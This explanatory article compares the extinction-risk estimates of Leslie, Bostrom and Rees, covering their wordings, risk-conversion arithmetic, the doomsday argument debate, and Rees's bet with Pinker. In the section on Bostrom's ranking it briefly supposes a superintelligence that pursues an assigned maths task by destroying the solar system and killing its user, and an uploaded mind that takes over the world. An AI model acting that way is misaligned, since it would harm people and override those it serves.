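# Early estimates of human extinction risk by Leslie, Bostrom and Rees

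## What did Leslie, Bostrom and Rees each estimate?

Estimates of human extinction risk are attempts to quantify the chance that humanity dies out or that its civilisation is ruined. Later writing on the subject often cites three early ones. John Leslie, a philosophy professor at the University of Guelph in Canada, gave the first in his book *The End of the World: The Science and Ethics of Human Extinction* (1996). Nick Bostrom, a philosopher of science then at Oxford, gave the second in *Existential Risks* (2002), a journal paper based on a 2001 draft. Martin Rees, a Cambridge cosmologist and Britain's Astronomer Royal, gave the third in *Our Final Century* (2003), published in the United States as *Our Final Hour*.

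The shorthand figures of 30%, 25% and 50% are estimates of different things. Leslie's 30% is the chance that every human being dies within 500 years, Bostrom's 25% is the chance of a wider class of disaster with no date attached, and Rees's 50% is the chance that present civilisation survives to 2100.

### Subjective probability

Each figure is a subjective probability, a number that expresses how strongly a person believes something will happen, rather than a measured frequency. For some hazards a frequency exists. Bostrom cites an estimate that a body at least a kilometre wide hits the Earth about once every 500,000 years, or roughly a 0.02% chance per century. Nobody can calculate a frequency for human extinction from all causes, because it has never happened and most of the dangers that worried these authors come from technologies that are new or do not exist yet.

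Bostrom defines the probability of a risk as the best current subjective estimate of it. His example is the first atomic bomb test, in 1945, which some people at the time feared would ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have done so. On Bostrom's definition the test was still an existential risk, because people then could not rule the disaster out and had to act on what they knew.

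Such a number is therefore hard to check. If civilisation is doing well in 2100, that will not show that Rees was wrong to put the odds at fifty-fifty in 2003. Betting markets can't do much to improve the estimates either. Bostrom suggests market odds as a rough illustration of what "best current estimate" means in other fields, but points out that only a fool would bet on human extinction, since the winner could never collect.

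### Extinction, existential disaster and civilisational setback

Leslie's subject was human extinction, the death of every human being. Bostrom coined a broader term, existential risk, for a risk that threatens either to wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or to "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". This covers extinction, but also outcomes in which people survive, for instance under a world government that permanently halts progress. An existential disaster is any one of these outcomes.

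Rees's figure is for a civilisational setback, which could be much milder than extinction. In an interview, Vision's *Our Fragile Future*, he explained that he meant a worldwide catastrophe on the scale of a major nuclear war, which many people could survive, and said he thought it unlikely that everyone would be wiped out.

Suppose an all-out nuclear war kills a billion people and wrecks most large cities, but the survivors rebuild over the next two centuries. This war would count towards Rees's estimate but not Bostrom's, because Bostrom classes disasters from which humanity can recover as "endurable" risks. If the survivors never regained modern technology, the war would also be an existential disaster by Bostrom's definition. It would count towards Leslie's estimate only if the survivors died out.

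Extinction would also end civilisation, so a consistent person cannot consider extinction by 2100 more likely than the ruin of civilisation by then. But civilisation could be ruined without humanity dying out, so a reader could accept Rees's odds and still think extinction this century very improbable.

### The wordings

Leslie wrote that humanity's chance of surviving another 500 years is "encouragingly high, perhaps as high as 70 per cent". The engineer Ronald Bracewell quoted the sentence in *Apocalypse sooner or later* (1996), a review of Leslie's book in Times Higher Education. Since 70% is Leslie's upper figure for survival, 30% is the lower end of his extinction risk rather than its middle.

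His other writing from that year fits this reading. A month before the book was due, Leslie wrote in *The end is nigh* (1996) that humanity had perhaps "little more than a half chance" of lasting another five centuries, and he put the risk at 40%. Both figures are far above the 5% he first thought of, before he considered the doomsday argument, under which our early place among all humans who will ever live implies a higher risk of early extinction. The abstract of his *Risking human extinction* (1999) was more optimistic, giving humans perhaps "a good chance" of surviving the same five centuries. Since his opinion shifted, it seems fair to treat 30% as a round number.

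Bostrom gave a lower bound for the probability that an existential disaster "will do us in". Near the end of a long survey of possible disasters, he wrote that his "subjective opinion" was that "setting this probability lower than 25% would be misguided", and he added that the best estimate might be considerably higher. He did not say what period the figure covers. In the paper's next paragraph he mentions "a couple of centuries or less" when ranking the dangers against one another, but he does not connect that period to the 25%. He again gave no period when he repeated the figure in a later article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET).

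In the prologue to his book, Rees wrote that the odds were "no better than fifty-fifty" that "our present civilisation on Earth" would survive to the end of the century. The British edition's subtitle, *The 50/50 Threat to Humanity's Survival*, was much more alarming because it suggested a 50% risk of human extinction, a figure Rees never gave. In a sceptical review, *A darker future for our pale blue dot*, Tickell (2003) suspected the publishers of wanting to frighten readers and noted that the title had originally ended in a question mark.

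| Author | Event | Time horizon | Author's words | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leslie, 1996 | Human extinction | 500 years | survival "perhaps as high as 70 per cent" | Hedged upper end for survival, so 30% is a lower end for extinction |
| Bostrom, 2002 | Existential disaster | None stated | "lower than 25% would be misguided" | Lower bound on the risk |
| Rees, 2003 | Civilisational setback | To the end of the 21st century, about 97 years | survival "no better than fifty-fifty" | Odds, with a ceiling on survival |

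Leslie, Bostrom and Rees each gave a minimum risk and allowed that the true risk could be higher. Writers who quote the figures as simply 30%, 25% or 50% omit that qualification. Rees omitted it himself in the *Vision* interview, where he changed "no better than fifty-fifty" to a 50 percent chance.

### Converting the figures to a common period

A 30% risk over 500 years is hard to compare directly with a 50% risk over 97 years. The usual solution is to assume that the chance of disaster is the same every year. Aird (2020), who compiled a public database of existential-risk estimates, converted the figures this way.

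If the annual risk is *r*, the chance of getting through one year is 1 − *r*, and the chance of getting through *n* years in a row is (1 − *r*) multiplied by itself *n* times, or (1 − *r*)ⁿ. For Leslie, survival over 500 years is 0.70:

- (1 − *r*)⁵⁰⁰ = 0.70, so *r* is about 0.0007, or 0.07% a year.
- Survival over one century is the fifth root of 0.70, about 0.931, which leaves a risk of 6.9% per century.

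The risk per century must be slightly higher than 6%, which is 30% divided by five, because humanity faces the fifth century's risk only if it has survived the first four.

For Rees, Aird counted 97 years from 2003 to 2100:

- (1 − *r*)⁹⁷ = 0.50, so *r* is about 0.0071, or 0.71% a year.
- Survival over a full hundred years is then about 0.49, a risk of 51% per century.

By this calculation, Rees's estimate of annual risk is ten times Leslie's. This doesn't show that they disagree, because the conversion accounts for the different periods their estimates cover but not for the different events.

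Bostrom's 25% cannot be converted to a risk per century, because the spreadsheet has a question mark for his number of years. The result would depend on the period assumed. It would be 25% per century if his estimate covered one century, about 13% if it covered two, and under 6% if it covered five, as Leslie's does.

The assumption of constant risk matters quite a lot, and there is good reason to think Leslie would have rejected it. *Doomsday rings twice*, a paper on an argument derived from the doomsday argument, quotes a passage from his book in which he calls "the next one and a half centuries" a "period of grave danger". He thought that if humanity survived that period, it would have an excellent chance of lasting a great many more millennia. A constant risk of 0.07% a year is incompatible with that view, since it would leave humanity less than one chance in a thousand of lasting another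 10,000 years.

Suppose that all of Leslie's 30% risk was spread evenly over those 150 years and that the remaining 350 years were safe. The chance of surviving the first century would then be 0.70 raised to the power of two thirds, or about 0.79. That is a risk of about 21%, three times the 6.9% that the standard conversion yields. Leslie gave no figure for the first century, so the 21% is not his estimate. The 6.9% also depends as much on how the conversion spreads the risk over time as on Leslie's estimate.

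If Rees's figure is extended at 0.71% a year, civilisation would have about a 3% chance of lasting five centuries. Rees gave no estimate for that period. In *A planet on the brink of oblivion*, Rees (2003) described his own century as the most crucial in the Earth's history, in which human choices could secure life's future indefinitely or foreclose it. He therefore had no reason to expect the same annual risk in the 2400s.

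### Earlier figures

People had estimated the risk of catastrophe before 1996, mostly from nuclear war. Bostrom gives two examples in a footnote. President Kennedy is said to have put the chance of war between the United States and the Soviet Union at "somewhere between one out of three and even". John von Neumann, the mathematician who helped shape early American nuclear strategy, reportedly thought it "absolutely certain" that there would be a nuclear war and that everyone would die in it. Both remarks are second-hand and concern only nuclear war. Only von Neumann's is about extinction, and it gives no date.

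A closer precursor dates from October 1969. NZPA-Reuter's *Mankind's Survival Prospects*, a news agency story from Brussels, reports that Daniel Moynihan, President Nixon's adviser on urban affairs, told an Atlantic assembly that mankind might have less than a 50-50 chance of surviving until 1980. His figure covered pollution and population growth as well as nuclear weapons. He was building on the work of the physicist Leo Szilard, who some years earlier had estimated the "half life" of mankind at 10 to 20 years.

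A half-life is the time it takes for the chance of survival to fall to one half, assuming constant risk. Szilard's shorter value implies a risk of nearly 7% every year and about one chance in a thousand of surviving a century. The later estimates were more optimistic than those of 1969. Leslie's 30% corresponds to a half-life of about 970 years for the species, and Rees's odds correspond to 97 years for present civilisation.

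J. Richard Gott, an astrophysicist at Princeton, used a quite different method in *Nature* in 1993. Gott (1997) explained it for general readers in *A grim reckoning*. The method uses only the age of the thing in question. If there is nothing special about the present moment, there is a 95% chance that it falls within the middle 95% of humanity's total lifetime. At the start of that range, one fortieth of the lifetime has passed, so the future is 39 times as long as the past, and at the end it is one thirty-ninth as long. Gott took the species to be about 200,000 years old and concluded with 95% confidence that it would last at least another 5,100 years but less than 7.8 million.

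That interval leaves only a 2.5% chance of extinction within the next 5,100 years. For Leslie's 500 years, the same reasoning gives 500 divided by 200,500, or about 0.25%, less than a hundredth of Leslie's own figure. The estimates differ so much because Gott's formula takes no account of warheads, viruses or any other possible cause of extinction. Gott thought this an advantage where no actuarial data exist, but it is hard to see it as one for readers who believe that the twentieth century changed the odds.

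Others had put a number on humanity's prospects before Leslie, Bostrom and Rees, but these three were the first whose totals, each covering dangers of every kind and backed by a published survey of them, became standard references for later writers. Bostrom helped establish the estimates with his IEET article, which lists Leslie's figure, Rees's odds and his own 25%. It also cites the American judge Richard Posner, who had called the risk greater than people commonly suppose but declined to give a number. The three estimates had little competition, and in 2002 Bostrom was still complaining that scholars had done more work on the habits of the dung fly than on existential risk.

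## How did Leslie arrive at 30%?

Leslie first surveyed the ways humanity might die out and put the total risk over the next five centuries at about 5%. He then raised that estimate to 30% because of the doomsday argument.

### The survey of dangers

Bracewell's review in Times Higher Education reproduces the book's list of 23 dangers. Seven were already well known: nuclear, biological and chemical warfare, loss of the ozone layer, greenhouse warming, pollution and disease. Another seven are natural disasters, such as volcanic eruptions, asteroid impacts and nearby supernovae. The remaining nine are man-made and less familiar, including genetic engineering, nanotechnology, computers and an unwillingness to rear children. "Something-we-know-not-what" appears among both the natural disasters and the man-made dangers.

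Leslie gave a shorter version of the survey in his February 1996 article. For most dangers, he argued that extinction was possible but did not say how probable it was. When the rabbit disease myxomatosis first reached Australia, it killed 998 of every thousand infected animals, and he asked whether something similar might soon hit humans, who increasingly live in cities and carry new strains around the world. A country that used a genetically engineered disease as a weapon might vaccinate its own people and find that the vaccine failed. Warming could release methane from land and seabed, which would cause more warming and release more methane. Loss of the ozone layer worried him mainly because of its effect on other species, especially the ocean's phytoplankton, since the world's plants and animals can't be protected with sunscreen.

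Some of the dangers were more speculative. A particle accelerator might produce a lump of quark matter that converted everything it touched into more of itself. A violent enough collision might tip space into a lower energy state, creating a bubble that would expand at nearly the speed of light and destroy the galaxy. Leslie thought that "grey goo", a runaway mass of tiny self-copying machines, was probably two or three centuries away. He considered ordinary computers the greater threat in the near future. Computers helped control nuclear weapons, and people working on artificial intelligence often expected them to overtake humans within a century. Several of those people thought it might be good if computers replaced humanity. Leslie disagreed, partly because he doubted that computers would ever be conscious.

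Leslie also thought some philosophical doctrines threatened human survival, "assuming that anyone listened to philosophers". One such doctrine, held by many philosophers, was that people who never come to exist cannot have a right to be born, which seems to imply that extinction would wrong none of them.

The 5% was his overall impression of all this. He called it a "guesstimate", though not one "pulled out of thin air". He did not divide it among the dangers in the article.

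Leslie had declined to combine the separate risks mathematically, on the grounds that the total risk could not exceed 100%. Bracewell objected that actuaries routinely combine several risks of death, year by year, and can calculate a life expectancy from the result. He thought that after so much technical discussion of risk, Leslie had merely told readers what he felt inclined to say.

Bracewell was right about the mathematics. If three independent dangers each have a 10% chance of ending humanity, the chance of surviving all three is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, so the total risk is 27.1%. Adding the three risks gives 30%, which is too high because it double-counts cases in which two of the disasters would have struck. With eleven such dangers, addition gives an impossible 110%, but the correct method gives about 69%. The total can never exceed 100%, so Leslie's reason for not combining the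 risks was poor.

But the correction would hardly have changed the 5%. If all 23 dangers were independent and equally likely, each would need a probability of about 0.22% to produce a 5% total, and adding those probabilities would give 5.1%. The main benefit of Bracewell's method is that Leslie would have had to give a number for each danger, and readers could then have disputed each one.

### The doomsday argument

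Brandon Carter, a Cambridge cosmologist, thought of the doomsday argument in the early 1980s but said little about it in public. Leslie became its main advocate. Unlike Gott's formula, his version starts from an estimate of the actual dangers and then adjusts it.

Mark Greenberg, who reviewed the book for the London Review of Books in 1999, explained the reasoning with an urn that contains either 10 or 100 balls, numbered from 1 upwards. You draw one at random and it is number 3. The chance of drawing that ball is 1 in 10 if the urn holds 10 balls and 1 in 100 if it holds 100, so the draw is ten times as likely if there are 10. If you thought the two possibilities equally likely beforehand, the odds are now 10 to 1 that the urn holds 10 balls, a probability of about 91%.

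Applied to humanity, the argument goes as follows:

1. Either humanity ends fairly soon (Doom Soon), or it lasts very much longer and many more people live in total (Doom Delayed). A survey of the dangers gives each hypothesis a prior probability.
2. Something like 60 billion humans have been born so far, and roughly a tenth of them are alive today.
3. You should reason as if you were a random draw from all the humans who will ever live.
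4. You are therefore more likely to find yourself among the people alive today if the total is small than if it is large.
5. So the fact that you are alive today should raise your probability for Doom Soon, just as ball 3 raised the probability of the smaller urn.

Almost all the controversy is about the third step, which Bostrom later named the self-sampling assumption. The fifth step follows from the others by Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of evidence.

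The doomsday argument's conclusion is only that the risk of extinction is higher than the dangers alone suggest. Bostrom explains in *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument* that the final probability still depends on the prior, which can legitimately come only from an assessment of the threats. Someone who began by thinking extinction extremely improbable could accept every step of the argument and still expect humanity to last.

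### From 5% to 30%

Leslie's article gives figures for the fourth step. If humanity died out soon, perhaps in the next century, about one in ten of all humans who ever lived would have been alive at the same time as his readers. If it survived for many more centuries at its present size, or colonised the galaxy, the proportion might be one in 10,000. Dividing the first proportion by the second gives a likelihood ratio of 1,000.

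A prior of 5% equals odds of 1 to 19. Multiplying by 1,000 gives odds of 1,000 to 19, or a 98% chance of Doom Soon. Bostrom's chapter *The Doomsday Argument* reaches the same result from the same prior by comparing totals of 200 billion and 200 trillion humans. Leslie also mentioned that the proportion might be less than one in ten million, which would push the risk above 99.99%.

His own estimates were far lower. The table works backwards from them to the likelihood ratio that each would require.

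| Risk after the doomsday argument | Odds of Doom Soon | Likelihood ratio needed, from a 5% prior |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (the book) | 3 to 7 | about 8 |
| 40% (the article) | 2 to 3 | about 13 |
| 98% | 1,000 to 19 | 1,000 |

The ratios of 8 and 13 are reconstructions from Leslie's percentages, and he may never have calculated them. Taken literally, a ratio of 8 would mean that only eight times as many humans will ever live under Doom Delayed as under Doom Soon. That is hard to reconcile with the colonisation of a galaxy, so he must have had some other reason for not raising his estimate further.

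Smith (1998) reports in a footnote to *John Leslie, The End Of The World*, a review of the book, that Leslie privately told him his estimate was 5% before considering the doomsday argument and 30% after. Leslie said the second figure was no higher because he believed the universe might well be significantly indeterministic, meaning that the present state of the world does not fix everything that will happen.

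This matters because the urn already holds a definite number of balls when you draw from it, so the draw is evidence about that number. If the future is open, there is not yet a definite number of humans for your position to be evidence about. A thought experiment in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* (Olum, 2000) shows the difference. An experimenter puts ten people in rooms 1 to 10. The tenth person then calls a coin toss, and if the call is wrong, the experimenter fills another 990 rooms. The first ten people learn nothing about the coin from their room numbers, since they would be in those rooms however it landed. Olum, a physicist at Tufts University, suspected that this was the reason for Leslie's worry about indeterminism. If future chance events will decide whether there is a nuclear war, people alive today are in much the same position as the first ten.

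Leslie thought the world might be indeterministic but wasn't certain, so for him the argument kept some of its force. One crude way to represent this is to take a weighted average of the 98% that follows if the argument works fully and the 5% that remains if it doesn't work at all. Giving the 98% a weight of about 27% produces his 30%, and a weight of about 38% produces his 40%. These weights are also reconstructions. Physics offers no obvious way to choose between them, and Leslie probably just picked a figure that felt right.

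The dates also suggest that the 30% may well be the older figure. *The End of the World* came out on 12 April 1996, only eight weeks after the article, and books take months to produce.

Leslie later became more cautious about the argument. In 1999 he referred to a "weakened form" of it that allowed for an indeterministic world. Leslie (2008), in *Infinitely long afterlives and the doomsday argument*, accepted that in such a world it might not support a strongly pessimistic conclusion. Leslie (2010), in *The risk that humans will soon be extinct*, called applying the underlying principle controversial but still thought it safe to conclude that humanity's chances of colonising the galaxy were not high.

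### Objections to the doomsday argument

The argument has had some distinguished supporters. The philosopher Antony Flew called it "manifestly valid" in a 1997 review of the book, in a passage that Smith quotes. Bostrom lists others whom Leslie had named to him, including the philosophers J. J. C. Smart and Michael Lockwood and the physicist Frank Tipler. But *Doomsday rings twice* says the argument persuades very few people, and even a sympathetic reviewer such as Tännsjö (1997), in *Doom soon?*, found it unconvincing.

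A good statistical method can still mislead a few of the people who use it. If all humans guess that they are not among the first tenth of humans ever to live, nine tenths of them will be right. This weakens the common objection that a Cro-Magnon could have used the same reasoning tens of thousands of years ago and would have been wrong, since the Cro-Magnon was among the tenth who guess wrong.

Greenberg's objections are more serious. He argued that the inference from ball 3 is valid only under two conditions. First, every ball in the urn must have an equal chance of being drawn. If balls 11 to 100 are heavy and always sink out of reach, you are just as likely to draw ball 3 from a full urn as from a small one, so drawing it is not evidence for either. Second, the ball you drew must have been certain to be in the urn, whether the urn was small or full. If the small urn could hold any ten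 of the balls numbered 1 to 100, ball 3 might not have been in it, and drawing ball 3 is again no evidence of a small urn.

Greenberg thought that humans could not meet both conditions at once. If you could have been any of the thousands of billions of people who will live under Doom Delayed, you can't be sure that you would have existed under Doom Soon, because most of those people never would. If you were instead bound to be among the first 100 billion whatever happened later, your early position was certain on both hypotheses, so it supports neither.

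Leslie replied that the only relevant question was how likely you were to find yourself in the twentieth century, given that you were born human. When Greenberg pressed him in a public exchange, Leslie added that a vast future population would make you exceptionally early even if you could not have been born later. Greenberg answered that this begged the question, because if you could not have been born at any other time, saying it is unlikely that you are exceptionally early just means it is unlikely that most humans will live in the future.

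Bostrom (2001) gave a better defence in *A Critical Look at Mark Greenberg's attempted refutation of the Doomsday argument*. He agreed that nobody draws people out of a pool of possible births, but argued that the third step concerns what it is reasonable to believe and requires no physical lottery. Suppose you have amnesia and don't know when you were born, and a reliable source tells you that the total number of humans will be either 200 billion or 200 trillion. If you then discovered that you were the 300 billionth human, you would know that the smaller total was false. Discovering that you were about the 60 billionth must therefore make the smaller total more probable, because it would be incoherent if learning your position could only ever count against that total.

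This seems a good answer to the complaint about random selection. It is less convincing on the second condition, because people with amnesia still know that they exist, and the critics think this fact is evidence too.

### Is your existence evidence of a large population?

If many more people live under Doom Delayed, there are many more chances for you to be one of them. Your existence should therefore raise your probability for Doom Delayed, even before you consider when you were born. Bostrom named this premise the self-indication assumption. The Dutch philosopher Dennis Dieks was probably the first to make this point, according to *The Doomsday Argument*, the Anthropic Preprint Archive's annotated list of papers, and Olum later gave it a full defence.

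It exactly cancels the doomsday argument. If the odds of Doom Soon again start at 1 to 19, and Doom Delayed involves 1,000 times as many people, your existence multiplies the odds of Doom Delayed by 1,000. The odds of Doom Soon therefore fall to 1 to 19,000. Your early position then multiplies the odds of Doom Soon by 1,000, which returns them to 1 to 19, a risk of 5%.

Leslie rejected the premise. *Investigations into the Doomsday Argument* (Bostrom, 1996) reports his answer that merely possible people do not find themselves anywhere. Suppose God tosses a coin once, creating ten people if it lands heads and one if it lands tails. For Leslie, your existence is no evidence about the coin, because you could not have found yourself not existing. He agreed that the answer would be different if God tossed the coin many times, because there would then be real groups of both sizes and most people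 would belong to the larger ones. Olum thought it strange that the right odds for a single toss should differ so much from the odds at which a sensible person would bet over a long series.

Leslie also had a counterexample to the self-indication assumption from astronomy. According to one theory, planets form only in a special region of the galaxy, near the distance from the centre at which stars keep pace with the spiral arms. The Sun is close to that region, which looks like strong support for the theory. But anyone who accepts the self-indication assumption must first penalise the theory for allowing so few observers, and the Sun's position then only offsets this penalty. Bostrom's counterexample is a "presumptuous philosopher" who hears of two otherwise equally plausible theories of the universe, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers. On the self-indication assumption,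 the philosopher can tell physicists that the theory with more observers is almost certainly true and that they need not run an experiment to decide between the two.

Olum accepted both results, though he admitted that the first was quite counterintuitive. He also suggested that theories of enormous universes might deserve lower priors, in which case the philosopher would be wrong.

Accepting the doomsday argument and cancelling it in this way both have drawbacks, but a reader does not have to choose between them. Bostrom and Ćirković (2003), in *The Doomsday argument and the self-indication assumption*, rejected Olum's premise and still found the doomsday argument inconclusive. Many critics agree that the argument fails but disagree about why, so it would be unwise to rest five sixths of an extinction estimate on it.

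### What remains is 5%

Without the doomsday argument, Leslie's estimate of the risk over five centuries is the 5% he started with. Readers who accept the argument still need a prior, and the final figure is very sensitive to it. With the reconstructed likelihood ratio of about 8, a prior of 1% would give a risk of roughly 8%, and a prior of 10% would give 47%.

The 5% is hard to judge because Leslie did not calculate it from separate probabilities. Some of his evidence also looks weaker now. In reply to one of Smith's criticisms, he cited a magazine report of forecasts that 45,000 mainframes might crash at the turn of the millennium and paralyse whole societies, which did not happen. Other dangers on his list may have been worse than he thought. If the risk is constant, 5% over five centuries is about 1% per century, which is still far higher than the risk from any natural hazard whose frequency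 scientists can measure, such as large asteroid impacts.

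## How did Bostrom and Rees arrive at their figures?

Neither Bostrom nor Rees calculated his figure. Bostrom surveyed the dangers as Leslie had, but he counted a wider range of outcomes as disasters and did not use the doomsday argument. Rees relied mainly on one trend, the growing ability of small groups and individuals to do enormous damage.

### Bostrom's four categories

Bostrom sorts existential disasters into bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers. Three of the four definitions depend on "posthumanity", his word for a society in which technology has made people far more capable and long-lived than we are.

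| Category | What happens | One of Bostrom's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Bang | Intelligent life from Earth dies out in a fairly sudden disaster | Someone releases tiny self-copying robots that eat the biosphere |
| Crunch | Human life continues but can never reach posthumanity | A world government uses surveillance or mind control to stop progress for good |
| Shriek | Posthumanity arrives, but in a form that realises very little of what was possible and desirable | A mind copied onto a computer makes itself superhuman and runs the world to suit itself |
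| Whimper | A posthuman civilisation gradually and irreversibly loses what people value | Competition eliminates everyone who spends resources on anything unproductive |

Bostrom's 25% covers all four categories, but only bangs always involve extinction. One of the crunches is "technological arrest", in which the step to posthumanity proves too difficult. Bostrom would count it as an existential disaster if people lived comfortably for another million years with roughly today's technology, though most of us would think that humanity had done rather well.

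Bostrom also considers an even broader reading, in which a desirable future must include as many as possible of the people alive now. On that reading, a smooth transition to posthumanity eighty years from now would be a shriek, because almost all of those people would have died before it came. He leaves open whether to accept this reading. The probability of an existential disaster therefore depends partly on which futures you consider desirable, and evidence about viruses or warheads cannot settle that.

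Bostrom does not divide the 25% among the categories. He thinks crunches much less likely than bangs, but he gives shrieks a "substantial" probability. Someone who put bangs at 13% and the other categories at 12% combined would meet his 25% minimum but think extinction only about half as likely as that figure suggests.

### The ranking of sudden extinctions

Bostrom lists eleven kinds of bang in rough order of probability, and offers the order as a basis for discussion. These are the top four:

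1. **Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology.** Self-copying robots the size of bacteria could destroy the biosphere. Bostrom thought them easier to design than a defence against them, and hard to regulate because building them would require no rare isotopes or large factories.
2. **Nuclear war.** He was unsure that it would kill everyone. But nobody understood the climatic effects well, and future arms races could produce larger arsenals than those of the Cold War.
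3. **Shutdown of a simulation.** If we are living in a computer simulation, whoever runs it could switch it off.
4. **Badly programmed superintelligence.** People might give a machine far cleverer than themselves the wrong goal. Bostrom imagines asking it to solve a mathematical problem, whereupon it turns the solar system into a giant calculator and kills the person who asked.

A genetically engineered disease ranks fifth. Natural pandemics, asteroids and runaway global warming take the last three places, below "something unforeseen". Of the top four dangers, people in 2002 had experience of managing only nuclear war, so there was little evidence for estimating the probability of the others.

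### Bostrom's two methods

Bostrom's "direct method" is to give each possible disaster a probability, add the probabilities and subtract the total from one to get the chance of success. The total will be too high if the probabilities overlap. Bostrom did not complete this calculation. He ranked the disasters instead of giving them numbers, and listed questions that an estimator would have to answer, such as how much harder it is to build a worldwide defence against destructive nanobots than to build the nanobots.

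The indirect method starts from general features of our situation, so it avoids some of the guesswork about future technology. Bostrom discusses four arguments of this kind.

The Fermi paradox is the puzzle that we see no sign of alien civilisations in a universe with so many planets. At least one step between a lifeless planet and a civilisation that spreads visibly through space must be extremely improbable. If we have not already passed that step, it lies ahead of us, and perhaps almost every advanced civilisation destroys itself. But Bostrom thinks several steps in our evolution could be improbable enough, such as the origin of the first self-copying molecules, so he concludes that we can learn little about our prospects from the paradox. He would change his mind if someone found independently evolved life on another planet, especially multicellular life, because that would make the early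 steps look more probable.

Observation selection effects arise because we can only observe a world in which we exist. Bostrom thinks the doomsday argument may be sound in theory, but that our case does not meet some of its conditions, so applying it to us would be a mistake. He instead uses selection effects to argue that our ancestors' survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, though this does not give him a figure for the risk. Even if most Earth-like planets lose all their life before intelligence evolves, all observers will be on the planets where life survived.

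Bostrom's simulation argument begins with the idea that advanced civilisations could run huge numbers of detailed simulations of their ancestors. If they did, most minds like ours would be simulated. Bostrom argues that anyone who thinks we are not in a simulation must therefore accept either that we are almost certain never to reach posthumanity or that almost no posthuman civilisation contains people who run many such simulations. He calls this conclusion pessimistic because it narrows the range of good futures. But the second possibility doesn't seem so bad, since a flourishing civilisation might ban these simulations or find them dull.

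The last argument is about psychological bias. Films and novels rarely show humanity suddenly dying out, because it makes a poor story, so people may find the idea less plausible than they should. Correcting for this might raise the estimate. But Bostrom admits that the research on how people judge risks is ambiguous, and that biases about personal dangers may not apply to the fate of the species.

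Bostrom then writes that the indirect arguments together add "important constraints", but that he has no room for the details. Two sentences later he gives the 25% figure, without a calculation connecting it to the arguments.

Bostrom did not apply the doomsday argument, so his figure is most fairly compared with Leslie's initial 5% rather than his 30%. Bostrom's minimum is five times as high, even though he cites Leslie's book for several of the dangers. His broader definition and open-ended horizon account for some of the gap. Nanotechnology is another likely reason, since Bostrom put it at the top of his list and Leslie expected no runaway disaster from it for two or three centuries.

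Bostrom had little practical need for a precise figure. He says a probability of about 1% would still justify "very serious attention" because so much is at stake. His rule of thumb for people who want to help humanity as a whole is to maximise the chance of avoiding existential disaster, and that advice would be much the same whether the risk were 5% or 25%.

### Rees's argument

Rees stated his odds in his book's prologue, which the bookseller eCampus reproduces. He started from the Cold War, which many experts, including some who had controlled nuclear policy, believed the world had been lucky to survive. Some put the cumulative risk of all-out nuclear war as high as 50%. That danger had receded by 2003, but Rees thought new rivalries could bring it back. He also pointed out that a risk that seems modest in any one year adds up over decades.

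If the experts' 50% applied to 44 years of Cold War and the annual risk was constant, that risk was about 1.6%, more than twice the 0.71% a year that Rees's odds imply for the present century. If the experts were right, his figure is not outlandish. But their estimate may be much too high, and numbers Rees gave later point to a lower one. In his lecture *The world in 2050 and beyond*, Rees (2014) put the annual risk of nuclear destruction during the Cold War at about 10,000 times the risk from asteroids. He had just said that an asteroid large enough to cause a global catastrophe arrives about every ten million years. Together these figures imply a nuclear risk of 0.1% a year, or about 4% over the whole Cold War.

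Rees expected other dangers to overshadow the nuclear one. A government needs conspicuous equipment to build a hydrogen bomb, but biotechnology uses small-scale equipment that also has innocent uses. In the prologue he imagined millions of people with a finger on the button of a doomsday machine, but conceded that this situation might be too unstable ever to arise. Much sooner, perhaps within a decade, he expected some individuals to be able to cause events on the scale of the worst terrorist attacks of the time. He worried less about organised groups with political aims, because they can't control where a disease spreads, than about a lone fanatic who thinks there are too many people.

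Rees did not spell out the arithmetic behind this fear. If a million people are able to cause a catastrophe and each has one chance in 100 million of doing so in a given year, the annual risk is about 1%, or about 62% over 97 years. If each person's chance is one in a billion, the risk over the same period is only about 9%. The argument is a good reason to worry, but because nobody knows how many such people there will be or how likely each is to act, it is a poor basis for choosing an estimate of 50% over one of 10%.

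Besides malice, Rees feared accidents, such as a pathogen escaping from a well-run laboratory or a devastating software error. He also discussed the possibility that particle experiments could destroy the Earth, but he thought this exceedingly unlikely, so it can hardly have contributed much to his odds.

Rees's remaining premise is that modern societies are fragile. In the 2014 lecture he noted that English villages kept functioning when the Black Death halved their populations. He thought modern societies could break down once hospitals overflowed, which would happen when a disease had killed well under 1% of people. Covid-19 gives some reason to doubt this, because it overwhelmed hospitals in many places without society breaking down. But Rees was also considering repeated attacks. In his 2003 article for Times Higher Education, he argued that people would come to realise that nobody could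 prevent further attacks, and that the disruption might become so pervasive that "society corrodes and regresses".

Even odds can't be calculated from any of this. In his interview with Vision, Rees said his 50-50 odds showed he was "very open-minded" about whether the coming century would bring improvement or catastrophe. People often say fifty-fifty when they mean they don't know, and Rees may partly have meant that.

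### The bet with Steven Pinker

Rees offered one of his predictions as a bet on Long Bets, a website for public wagers. He predicted that a single case of "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties within six months, starting no later than the end of 2020. By bioerror he meant an accident with the same effect as an attack. The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker accepted the bet in 2017, with $400 at stake for charity. They described it in a joint article, Rees (2021), in *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker*, where Rees said he had fervently hoped to lose.

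Pinker had written two books documenting long declines in violence, poverty and disease. He argued that a specific kind of extreme event is unlikely if it has never happened before. He added that few people want senseless destruction, and only a fraction of them have the knowledge and discipline to engineer a superbug. Rees replied that the good trends were real but could create false confidence, since a sudden loss can wipe out many years of gradual gains, as it does in financial markets.

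Covid-19 then caused well over a million casualties. The bet excluded natural pandemics, so the result depended on whether the virus had escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan. In the first week of 2021, most experts thought it had jumped from animals to people, which would have made Pinker the winner. He and Rees agreed they could not rule out a leak and postponed the decision.

Pinker and Rees eventually borrowed a test from Metaculus, a forecasting website, as Pinker explained in *Betting men* (2024). Matt Ridley, a science writer and friend of both men, gave the terms in the Spectator in December 2024. Rees would win if, by the end of that year, at least two of 11 listed public health agencies had stated that a laboratory leak was more likely than not. With under a month to go, none had, and Pinker expected to win.

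By then, both men leaned towards a leak, the explanation that would have made Rees right. Pinker told Ridley that he put its probability at 0.6. He acknowledged that winning the bet would not settle the scientific question. The result would also be little evidence for or against Rees's 50% estimate. Covid-19 killed millions of people without ending civilisation, so Rees could have won the bet and still been far too gloomy about the century.

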